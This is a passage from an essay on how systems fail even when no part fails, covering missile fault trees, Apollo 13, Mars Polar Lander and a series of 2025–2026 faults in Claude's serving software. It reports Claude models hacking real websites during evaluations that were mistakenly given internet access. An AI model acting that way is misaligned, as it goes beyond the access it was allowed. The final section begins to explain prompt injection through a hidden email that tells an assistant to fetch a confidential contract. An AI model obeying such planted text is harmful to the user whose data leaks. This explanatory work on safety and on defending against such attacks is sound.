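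A fault tree for Mercury-Redstone 1 under these rules might have included a relay that closed by itself and a plug that broke, but probably not two working prongs that came out 21 milliseconds apart, unless the analyst already suspected the timing. The Atlas F explosion at Walker site 5 would also have been difficult to analyse this way, because an officer switched off the power on purpose.

These limits come from the ground rules more than from fault trees. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a later guide for aircraft designers, told analysts to include both deliberate and inadvertent human errors. Its sample tree, for the loss of steering during take-off, also includes an accidental interface, in which a nearby part comes loose and jams the rudder pedal linkage. This was one of the most important faults in the tree. A cover over the linkage and four other changes reduced the calculated probability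 by nearly two-thirds. The aircraft was imaginary, but the example shows that a tree can include such faults if someone thinks of them.

Drawing a fault tree can also expose a mismatch before anyone calculates a probability. Before drawing one, Boeing's analysts had to establish how the system operated and chart the flow of its functions. They then had to follow each fault to "the lowest significant level of interface" with other equipment. An engineer who traces a signal from Sylvania's cabinet to Autonetics' computer may well discover that the two firms expect different things of it.

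The calculated probabilities deserve less trust. The Fletcher Committee thought the chance that analysts had overlooked the worst kind of failure was much higher than the probabilities they quoted, so "probabilities that small have very little meaning." In our example, a one in a thousand chance that the analysts have missed a mismatch that leaves only one channel working would add 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ to the probability of failure, which is as much as the entire original estimate.

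Bell's engineers largely agreed. They wrote that their figures were "not sacred" and that people tended to forget the "shaky foundations" of such numbers. They still found the figures useful for locating the weakest parts of a design. This is a good defence, because a comparison between two parts can be right even if both estimates are too low, but it does not apply to a part that is missing from the tree. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote more generally in *Fault Tree Handbook* that if the model of a system is badly wrong, a decision based on it will be wrong too.

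### What could catch a mismatch

The monthly meetings gave engineers from different firms one opportunity to compare their trees and find that one firm had assumed a voltage or a delay that another did not provide. But the meetings' stated purpose was to exchange data for the trees, and a mismatch would come up only if somebody asked about it.

Design reviews could go further, because reviewers could question the baseline itself. The Fletcher Committee recommended permanent "devil's advocate" teams. It also believed that people could have suggested all of its safety features two or three years earlier, at the formal design inspections. Because the Air Force was developing, testing and deploying Minuteman at the same time, the committee thought most safety studies needed to begin about three years ahead. Bell's study is dated two months after the first missile was due to be ready.

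Tests of the whole system are the most direct way to find a mismatch. A combination of failures with a probability of one in a million is almost impossible to find by testing, and it would take about three million successful trials to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability is no higher. But a mismatch is present in every trial, so a single test can reveal it if the test reproduces the relevant conditions. The checks on Mercury-Redstone 1 did not, because the rocket was electrically grounded. Fault trees and integrated tests therefore complement each other.

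The Air Force had suitable places for such tests. Engineers at Seattle built facilities as close to the real ones as was practical, and the programme at Vandenberg added operational conditions and crew training. In September 1961, however, the committee found that the Seattle engineers were mainly trying to get the system to work. It also found no definite plan for testing several aspects of safety, although it had heard that one was coming.

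Boeing later wrote that the Minuteman fault trees had helped engineers remove or control many hazards before they caused accidents, and that the Air Force rated Minuteman its "safest" intercontinental missile. Boeing was promoting the method at the time and did not list the hazards. The rating is also weak evidence for fault trees, because Minuteman used solid propellant and so carried none of the liquid oxygen that fed the Atlas F fires.

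## Apollo 13 and Mars Polar Lander

Boeing took a missile's design as given in its fault trees, so a mismatch between two firms' equipment could exist in every missile without appearing in the tree. Similar mismatches later destroyed an oxygen tank on Apollo 13 and probably the Mars Polar Lander. Investigators of both accidents found that one document set a requirement and the next left part of it out.

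### The oxygen tank's switches

Apollo 13 left for the Moon on 11 April 1970 with three astronauts aboard. Almost 56 hours later, a fire broke out inside one of the two oxygen tanks in the service module, the section that carried the main engine and supplies. The tank failed, and the other one began to leak. The fuel cells needed this oxygen to make electricity, so the crew also lost their main source of power. They survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat.

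Each tank could hold 320 pounds of very cold oxygen at roughly 900 pounds per square inch. As the crew used the oxygen, the pressure fell, and two electric heaters inside the tank restored it by warming what was left. Each heater had a thermostatic switch that was supposed to cut the current at about 80 degrees Fahrenheit.

According to the Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations*, the trouble began with a change of voltage. North American Rockwell, the prime contractor, hired Beech Aircraft to make the tanks. North American's 1962 specification called for 28 volts of direct current, which the spacecraft supplied. To save time, the company revised this in 1965 so that the heaters would run on 65 volts from ground equipment when technicians pressurised a tank before launch. If a heater's resistance stays the same, its heat output rises with the square of the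 voltage, so 65 volts produce (65/28)² ≈ 5.4 times as much heat as 28.

Beech ordered switches for the new tanks without updating the switch specification, and the switches it used were rated for only 30 volts. Such a switch can carry current from a 65-volt supply while it is closed, because there is hardly any voltage between touching contacts. When the contacts start to separate, most of the supply voltage appears across a tiny gap, and the current can jump the gap as an electric arc. At 65 volts the arc welded the contacts together, so the switch stuck closed when the heater needed to turn off.

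Four organisations had a chance to notice.

| Organisation | What it did | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| North American Rockwell | Raised the ground voltage to 65 | Did not check the switch against the ground equipment |
| Beech Aircraft | Ordered the switches and built the tank | Kept the old switch specification |
| NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center | Issued the test criteria, which allowed 65 to 85 volts for any length of time | Did not know that the switches would fail to protect the tank |
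| Kennedy Space Center | Ran the heaters before launch | Assumed that the switches would protect the tank |

None of them required a test in which a switch had to open at 65 volts under load. Beech checked that the switches opened and closed, but it did this in an oven, without the heater current running through them. Similar tanks had worked on every crewed flight from Apollo 7 to Apollo 12, but those flights had not revealed the problem either. The oxygen in a tank normally kept the switches cool and closed, and they would have had to open in flight only if the tank was nearly empty.

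### Eight hours of heating

The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Review and Analysis of Apollo 13 Accident* says that the tank that failed was on a shelf in another service module in October 1968. Workers at North American tried to lift the shelf out, but they had left one bolt in place by mistake. The lifting fixture broke and the shelf dropped about two inches. The shelf passed its later tests, but the jolt may have displaced a loosely fitting tube inside the tank that technicians used to fill and empty it.

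During a countdown rehearsal in March 1970, technicians tried to drain both tanks to about half full by pumping in gas to push the liquid out. In the damaged tank, the gas apparently leaked past the loose tube, and the tank stayed 92 percent full. On 27 March, after several more attempts, they decided to boil the oxygen off with the tank's heaters and ran them on 65 volts for about eight hours.

Early in those eight hours, the switches reached their temperature limit, started to open and probably welded shut. Later tests indicated that parts of the heater assembly could have reached 1,000 degrees, hot enough to crack or destroy the Teflon insulation on the nearby fan wires. The tank's temperature reading went off the top of its scale, and an ammeter on the control panel would have shown that the heater current never stopped, but nobody noticed either sign. The technicians broke no rule, because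 the voltage and current were within the limits in their test document.

Engineers from NASA and both contractors then discussed whether to fly with this tank. Replacing the shelf would have taken at least 45 hours and might have damaged something else. They concentrated on the loose tube, and asked Beech to test whether it could cause a dangerous short circuit in the quantity gauge. Beech found that it could not. Many of the engineers did not know how long the heaters had been on. The board concluded that the engineers would have replaced the tank if they had known about the long heating and the failed switches.

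During the flight, the crew switched on the fans to stir the oxygen. A short circuit in the damaged wiring set fire to the insulation, and the tank failed about a minute and a half later. The rising pressure should have triggered the master alarm, but a low-pressure warning from a hydrogen tank was already active, and the alarm logic blocked a second alarm from the same subsystem. The alarm would have helped people diagnose the problem, though nobody could have saved the tank by then.

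### A touchdown 1,500 metres up

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. Lockheed Martin had built it for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, for about half the cost of the previous Mars lander. To save money, the project had designed the spacecraft to send no data during its descent. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) therefore had to reconstruct the probable cause from the design and ground tests.

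The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to shut them down. The sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs swung out, and engineers had seen this in tests. According to the JPL Special Review Board, the landing would then have gone like this:

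1. The legs unfold about 1,500 metres above the surface, and at least one sensor gives a false signal.
2. The software reads each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two "touchdown" readings in a row, it stores the value "true" for that leg.
3. The false signal ends, but nothing resets the stored value to "false".
4. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checks whether any sensor is stuck on. The sensors now read correctly, so they all pass.
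5. The software may now act on a touchdown. It has a stored "true" from a healthy sensor, so it shuts down the engines.

The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second at that height. Mars's gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so after falling 40 metres it would have been moving at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 21.6 metres per second, or nearly 50 miles an hour.

A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds cannot trigger the fault, because it cannot produce two readings in a row, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always triggers it. Between those lengths, the result depends on when the readings fall, and a signal of d milliseconds has a (d − 10)/10 chance of triggering the fault. If all three legs gave 15-millisecond signals, for example, each would have a 50 percent chance, and the chance that at least one triggered the fault would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent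 (assuming the three are independent). In two tests with the legs of a similar lander, at realistic temperatures, the longest signals lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds, both long enough to be certain to shut the engines down.

The equipment responded normally to a signal but at the wrong time, as happened on Mercury-Redstone 1, when an engine cutoff signal came while the rocket was still on its pad.

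### The missing sentence and the missed tests

Lockheed Martin's system requirements prohibited using the touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height the project later changed to 40 metres. The rule was meant to guard against faulty sensors and false signals, but it did not mention either. When engineers copied the requirements into the software specification, they left this rule out. The board thought the omission might explain why the programmers never reset the stored value. This is plausible, but including the rule might not have prevented the error. A programmer could have taken "use" to mean acting on the data and still have recorded it earlier, as the software did.

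The software also had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, because sudden changes in the computer's workload had caused problems on other missions. If the software had started reading them at 40 metres, the false signals would already have ended.

The project had several chances to find the fault:

- On 16 June 1997 a test of the legs revealed the false signal. Two weeks later engineers went through the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the meeting.
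- Tests of the software checked it against its written specification, which no longer contained the rule.
- In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running. An error in a drawing had led to incorrect wiring, so the software received nothing from the sensors. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the feet to confirm that the sensors worked, but they did not unfold the legs again.
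- Engineers tested a sensor that was permanently on. The software correctly ignored it, which gave them confidence in the design.

After NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL formed a team of more than 50 experts to look for anything that could go wrong with the landing. Their fault tree included a premature touchdown signal, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing satisfied them, and they issued their final report two days before the landing. The analysts had drawn the correct branch but relied on an incorrect description of the code, so the limits of fault trees were not the problem here.

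An engineer finally found the fault by accident during a test on the lander planned for 2001. The engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early and let go of it, and the engines later shut down too soon. The fix was one line of code that reset the stored value.

### How certain the cause is

The board wrote that there was "little doubt about the probable cause" but could not rule out others. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists some of them, including a loss of control and a landing site too rough for the lander. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (MPIAT) also called the early shutdown the most probable cause and added that the parachute might have covered the lander after touchdown.

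The tests justify very high confidence that the software was faulty and that the fault would probably have destroyed any lander that reached its final descent, but they cannot establish that this lander got that far. Two small probes that travelled with it to Mars were also lost, and they did not depend on the lander's touchdown software. An earlier failure could therefore have affected all three, such as a failure to separate from the stage that carried them. However, the board had several plausible explanations for the loss of the probes alone, so the losses need not share a cause.

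### Errors in Voyager and Galileo

Errors of this kind were already familiar at JPL. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz studied software errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classified 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These errors came mainly from written requirements that differed from what the spacecraft needed and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software seems to have had both problems.

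Lutz's sampling method probably overrepresents interface faults. Programmers usually test each piece of software before integration, which removes many of its internal errors, but a wrong assumption about another piece may stay hidden until the two are combined. The sample also contains only errors that testing caught. It therefore shows that interface misunderstandings were an important source of dangerous errors at this stage of development, but not what share of spacecraft losses they cause.

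### Why reliable parts can make an unsafe whole

A reliable part meets its specification, but a specification covers only the behaviour and conditions its writers thought of. Every part can therefore meet its specification while the whole system does something dangerous. Making each part more reliable will not prevent this, because the parts already do what their specifications require.

Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* lists three assumptions behind analysing parts separately. One is that the parts don't affect each other through feedback loops, but the diesels in the Atlas F silo at Walker site 5 powered the pumps that cooled them. Another is that a part behaves the same way alone as it does in the system, but Apollo 13's switches opened properly in Beech's oven and welded shut in the tank. The last is that the parts fit together simply enough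 for engineers to consider the connections separately from the parts, but on Mars Polar Lander the meaning of a sensor reading depended on whether the legs had just unfolded.

Leveson instead starts from constraints on the whole system, such as "the engines must keep running until the lander is on the ground". This constraint involves the engines, legs, sensors and software, so no single part's specification will include it unless somebody works out what each part must do to satisfy it.

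Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five accidents between 1996 and 1999 and finds that in most of them the parts operated according to their specifications. In the simplest example, Mars Climate Orbiter, a ground program gave thruster data in English units, while the navigators' models required metric ones. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the thrusters' effect by that factor, and the spacecraft flew too low into the atmosphere.

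The European rocket Ariane 5 shows why a backup may not help. It had two guidance computers, a main one and a backup, both running software from the earlier Ariane 4. Shortly after launch in 1996, both received the same unexpected value and shut down as designed. The rocket then went off course and broke up.

The other two accidents fit this pattern less well. A military satellite called Milstar ended up in the wrong orbit because an engineer entered an incorrect constant in a file. This is closer to a component failure, because checking the file by itself could have caught the error. NASA and the European Space Agency lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO for four months after a series of mistakes in its operation. Leveson chose these accidents because they involved software, so they are weak evidence of how often spacecraft fail in this way.

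### Is every mismatch a badly specified part?

A critic could reply that these accidents differ from ordinary component failures only in how the specifications were written. Beech should have specified a switch that could open at 65 volts, and Lockheed Martin should have specified software that ignored early signals. The switch and the software would both have failed those specifications, so on this view "no part failed" means only that somebody wrote a bad specification.

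The critic is partly right about both spacecraft. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, write that the lander's legs and software "performed correctly". The software did meet its own specification, but it violated at least the intention of the system requirement that the specification should have included. The Apollo heaters are harder to judge. North American's revised specification required them to run on 65 volts only while technicians pressurised the tank, and the switches could handle that because they stayed closed. The test document, however, allowed 65 volts with no time limit. Beech's heaters may therefore have met the specification as written for the one job it mentioned, although the board still called both firms' specifications inadequate.

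After an accident like this, it is always possible to attribute it to one badly specified part, and there is usually more than one candidate. Apollo 13 would not have lost its tank if Beech had used a stronger switch, if Kennedy had used a weaker power supply, or if the test document had limited the heating time. The choice among them affects who pays for the repair and how the accident appears in statistics. It has much less effect on the repair itself, because Mars Polar Lander needed the same line of code whatever the fault was called.

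If we call the switch a bad component, we would probably also try to prevent another failure by testing switches more thoroughly, but more tests at 30 volts would not have helped. The supplier would have needed information about equipment that another organisation operated in Florida to know that 65 volts mattered. Anyone who wants to specify every part correctly has to study the whole system first, so the critic's solution requires the same work as Leveson's.

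Still, preventing these accidents did not require a new theory of safety. The revised voltage and the 12-metre rule were both written down, and someone could have found the gaps by comparing each document with the one at the next level down.

### Can anyone foresee these accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he argued that some technologies will have "normal" accidents, which nobody can foresee or prevent. According to Dulac and colleagues, he attributed these to interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways that people did not plan and cannot quickly understand, and tight coupling, where a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can stop it. Perrow thought extra safety devices made a system more complicated and so could cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor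 in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this type if an accident would be extremely serious.

Dulac and colleagues accept that the two properties are dangerous and that redundancy, meaning spare parts and backups, often disappoints. But they object that redundancy is the only engineering solution Perrow considers. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, remove unnecessary connections or add an interlock, and several of these changes make a system simpler. Engineers also do not have to predict every cause of an accident to protect against it. Ships carry lifeboats, for example, even though nobody can list all the ways a ship might sink. Dulac and colleagues add that accidents can happen without any failed parts, whereas Perrow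 concentrated on combinations of failures.

Apollo 13 strongly supports this answer. Its spare oxygen tank was on the same shelf as the one that failed and lost its oxygen too, so redundancy did give less protection than expected. But the lunar module saved the crew, although nobody had predicted the welded switches. The board's first recommendation was to keep wiring and motors that could short-circuit out of contact with the oxygen, or otherwise to rule out an electrical fire in the tank. This would protect the crew from a spark even if nobody had foreseen its cause.

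Perrow's argument is stronger when applied to a whole design rather than to one accident. Any particular mismatch may be easy to find, but a spacecraft has many places where one could go unnoticed. Suppose a design contains 500 mismatches and engineers have a 99 percent chance of finding each one. The chance that they find all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Safety measures also contributed to both accidents. The technicians at Kennedy left the heaters on because they trusted the thermostatic switches, and the lander's software let a signal from one leg stop the engines so that the lander would not tip over.

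A mismatch can remain in a design without causing an accident. Leveson and her colleagues are right that engineers can limit the damage without finding every cause, but this works best when there is time to act or somewhere to escape to. The Apollo crew had a second spacecraft and several days to get home. Mars Polar Lander, with its engines off 40 metres above the ground, would have hit the surface in a little over two seconds.

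## Claude service faults in which the model itself had not changed

In April 2024 some users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 models had got worse since their launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was a fixed file that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded and ran with the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," Clinton wrote in the reply, which the programmer Simon Willison reposted.

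This argument holds only if the software is the same on every server and stays the same. By August 2025, neither was true. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software around the model that made Claude's answers worse that summer. In April 2026, the company explained three more changes to the software around the model that had made Claude Code, its programming assistant, worse.

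### Wrong servers and stray Thai characters

Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. It runs the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, but customers are supposed to get equally good answers from all three.

The trouble began on 5 August 2025 with a routing error. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The routing software started sending some shorter requests to these servers, at first about 0.8 percent of all Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 percent. Anthropic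 did not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests.

The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably be sent there again with the next one. Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 requests, and 0.8 percent of the total, or 800, are misrouted. If the errors were spread evenly, no user would have more than one misrouted request. With perfectly sticky routing, all 800 would come from just eight users. The real pattern was between these extremes, since about 30 percent of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix everywhere on 18 September.

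On 25 August a separate configuration mistake on the TPU servers began to corrupt Claude's output. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Anthropic said that an answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and that code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. They also added a test for unexpected characters to the checks they make before installing new software. Anthropic gave no figure for the share of requests affected.

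### How the most likely token could disappear

The third fault, in the code that chooses the next token, came from software that Anthropic installed on 25 or 26 August. (The postmortem gives both dates, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the log it kept during the incident, gives the later one.)

The serving software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. To avoid nonsense, it first discards the unlikely tokens, keeping the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. This requires ranking the tokens, which is complicated because Claude is too large for one chip and its probabilities are spread over many.

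Claude's probabilities were in a 16-bit format called bf16, which saves memory by rounding heavily. But the TPU's processor natively uses a more precise 32-bit format, fp32, so the compiler that translates programs into TPU instructions could, by default, switch some operations to fp32 to make them faster. Two operations that were supposed to identify the same token as most likely could then use different numbers.

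In a simplified example with invented probabilities, two tokens have probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4008. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/512, which are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to 205/512, or about 0.4004. An operation using bf16 has to break a tie and may choose the first token, while an operation using fp32 chooses the second. Now suppose one operation finds the highest probability in fp32, 0.4008, and another keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that high. Both tokens are dropped, including the most likely one, because 0.4004 is less than 0.4008.

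This is an interface fault. Each operation is correct at its own precision, but one assumes that the other uses the same precision.

Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024, when its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token even on a setting that should always choose it. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mixed precision, rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding an error in "approximate top-k", a fast operation for finding the most likely tokens. The operation was supposed to be inaccurate only for the least likely of these, but for some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together) it returned completely wrong results.

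Losing the top token can do a lot of damage. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 and the first disappears, the software must choose between the other two, whose probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40.

The error was hard to reproduce because it could depend on which operations ran before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users' reports matched the fault. Engineers never reproduced the error on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. They then replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to fp32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

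### Why the evaluations found so little

Anthropic normally checked new software with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and gave it to a small "canary" group of users first. These evaluations did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a bad token in the middle of a task may not change the final score.

Part of the problem was also statistical. Suppose a model normally answers 80 percent of an evaluation's questions correctly, and a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests and halves the success rate on those. The overall score then falls by only 0.32 percentage points. For a difference this small to be twice its standard error, each of the two runs being compared would need about 125,000 questions. When the fault peaked at 16 percent of requests, the score would fall by 6.4 points, and about 310 questions per run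 would be enough. But even 125,000 questions would not detect the fault if they bypassed the faulty router. Anthropic's plans afterwards included making its evaluations more sensitive and running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Engineers also can't just check that a server returns the same text as yesterday, because healthy servers often don't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times on standard serving software and got 80 different answers. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can change with the batch size. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can too. When the company used code that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in one test this increased the time for a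 job from 26 seconds to 42.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) shows that changing the numerical precision can also change the outputs, even when the software always takes the most likely token. The paper's remedy reduces the difference but does not guarantee identical outputs. It adds less than 4 percent to the response time for small batches on one type of chip.

Users' reports were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which had looked routine.

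### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code, a scaffold for programmers, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect customers who sent requests directly to the models through Anthropic's API.

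On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. Nothing had malfunctioned, and Anthropic wrote in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the model file, but the company had knowingly accepted a slightly less capable product, and many users would not care about the distinction.

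The second change, on 26 March, affected the session history, which normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning so that the model can work out why it made a particular edit. Anthropic keeps recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour's inactivity the text is no longer in the cache, so engineers decided to delete the old reasoning rather than pay to process it again. Claude Code was supposed to do this once, when the user came back.

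Instead, it made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. The model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its approach, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also meant that requests no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic corrected the fault on 10 April.

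The last change came on 16 April with the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Anthropic added a line to the standing instructions limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

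InfoQ (2026) also reported an outside analysis by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to start editing before studying the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings fit both the lower effort and the lost reasoning, but the two changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, so it is hard to tell from usage records how much each contributed.

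The fault that deleted Claude's reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, tests of small pieces of code and of the whole program, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Many employees used versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one. An unrelated internal experiment made the fault harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

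Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, with access to the other code repositories they needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the fault and Opus 4.6 did not. The company is now giving code reviewers access to additional repositories so they can check what the code on the other side of an interface does.

### What a safety test is a test of

Like a quality evaluation, a safety evaluation gives a result that applies only to the configuration the testers used. Suppose they test a model through the API, at high effort and with the full history, and find that it refuses dangerous requests. In early April 2026, a Claude Code user could have been using the same model at medium effort with most of its earlier reasoning missing, a combination the test would not have covered.

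Neither of Anthropic's accounts describes a dangerous answer caused by these faults, and a model that loses its plan may well be less able to cause harm. But such faults could also make harm more likely. If the most likely first token of an answer begins a refusal and the serving software drops that token, the answer will begin differently. A test on another type of chip would not reveal this.

Testing every configuration quickly becomes expensive. Three kinds of chip, two groups of servers, three levels of effort, and sessions that have or have not been idle give 36 combinations for one model, before anyone edits its instructions. Companies can reasonably test a selection of these, but they then need evidence that the others behave the same way. Some differences are deliberate. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model, and Fable 5 has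 additional safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. We can therefore learn little about whether Mythos 5 will block a request by testing whether Fable 5 does.

A difference that nobody knows about is more dangerous, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) illustrates. In May 2025 Anthropic began using classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 these did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talked to its models and rated their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious conversations for review, much as a shared connector on Minuteman could defeat two protections at once.

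Anthropic later used a model to search what the contractors and its own teams had written on these platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, the company's February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and it now considers other gaps of this kind more likely. Even a perfect test of the classifiers would not have revealed this gap, because the classifiers were not running.

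A test can also be misconfigured. In some cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, which is standard practice in such tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counts 141,006 runs with unintended internet access, including three incidents in which the model hacked real websites. He adds that Anthropic noticed only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, such evaluations should by default run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model's own API.

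### How closely this resembles the missiles

| Change | When the harm appeared | Best classification | Days until Anthropic began the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | A short request reached a long-context server | Component failure in the router | 30 |
| Corrupted output | The request ran on a misconfigured TPU server | Component failure | 8 |
| Token selection | Certain batch sizes and model configurations | Component failure, previously hidden by the workaround for an interface fault | About 10 for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
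| Lower default effort | The user kept the default | Deliberate trade-off | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | The session had been idle for over an hour | Component failure in the scaffold | 15 |
| Length limit | The new line combined with other changes to the instructions | Closest to an interface fault | 4 |

A minority of these faults were interface faults in the strict sense, as was also true in the Air Force's design briefs. The faults resemble the missile failures more closely in how they came about. People changed one part for a sensible reason, and the harm depended on something else in the system. For example, the load-balancing change of 29 August made an existing routing error about 20 times more common at its peak. Similarly, extra weight on Mercury-Redstone 1 exposed a weakness in an old plug.

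Claude Code's deletion fault closely resembles the one on Mars Polar Lander. In both, the software stored a signal that was valid for one moment and kept acting on it afterwards. Conditions in Anthropic's internal versions hid the fault from the checks, as the electrical ground did during Mercury-Redstone's checkout. The flag that disabled the bioweapon filters is more like the "nonessential" power line at Walker site 5, whose name did not indicate everything that would stop when someone switched it off.

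Users of Claude lost time and money and got worse answers, but none of the six changes caused an explosion or was an accident in the sense used for the missiles. No attacker was involved, unlike when hostile text reaches a model through its tools. The Air Force could not recover a lost silo, but engineers could undo a change to Claude's service by reinstalling the old software.

Anthropic also controlled nearly all the parts, whereas Ramo-Wooldridge had to deal with contractors who withheld documents. The TPU compiler was an exception. Anthropic had to send an example of the top-k error to the engineers who had developed the operation, but it did not have to wait for them because it could stop using the operation. Common ownership makes a mismatch easier to repair but does not ensure that anyone will find it. Anthropic's reviewers could in principle read all of the company's code, and they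 still missed the deletion fault.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes of the Claude Code problems. Other AI companies may have had similar faults without publishing them. Users did much to expose these six faults, because people complain when their programming assistant gets worse. The bioweapon filters were missing for eleven months, far longer than any of the six faults lasted, and a contractor whose conversation was not blocked had no reason to report a problem.

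## EchoLeak and instructions hidden in data

The faults in Claude's service harmed users without any attacker. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that an AI system will read while working for someone else. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails. The scaffold fetches the emails, joins them to the employee's request and its own standing instructions, and gives the model everything as one sequence of tokens. If a stranger has sent an email telling the assistant to find a confidential contract, the model may do so.

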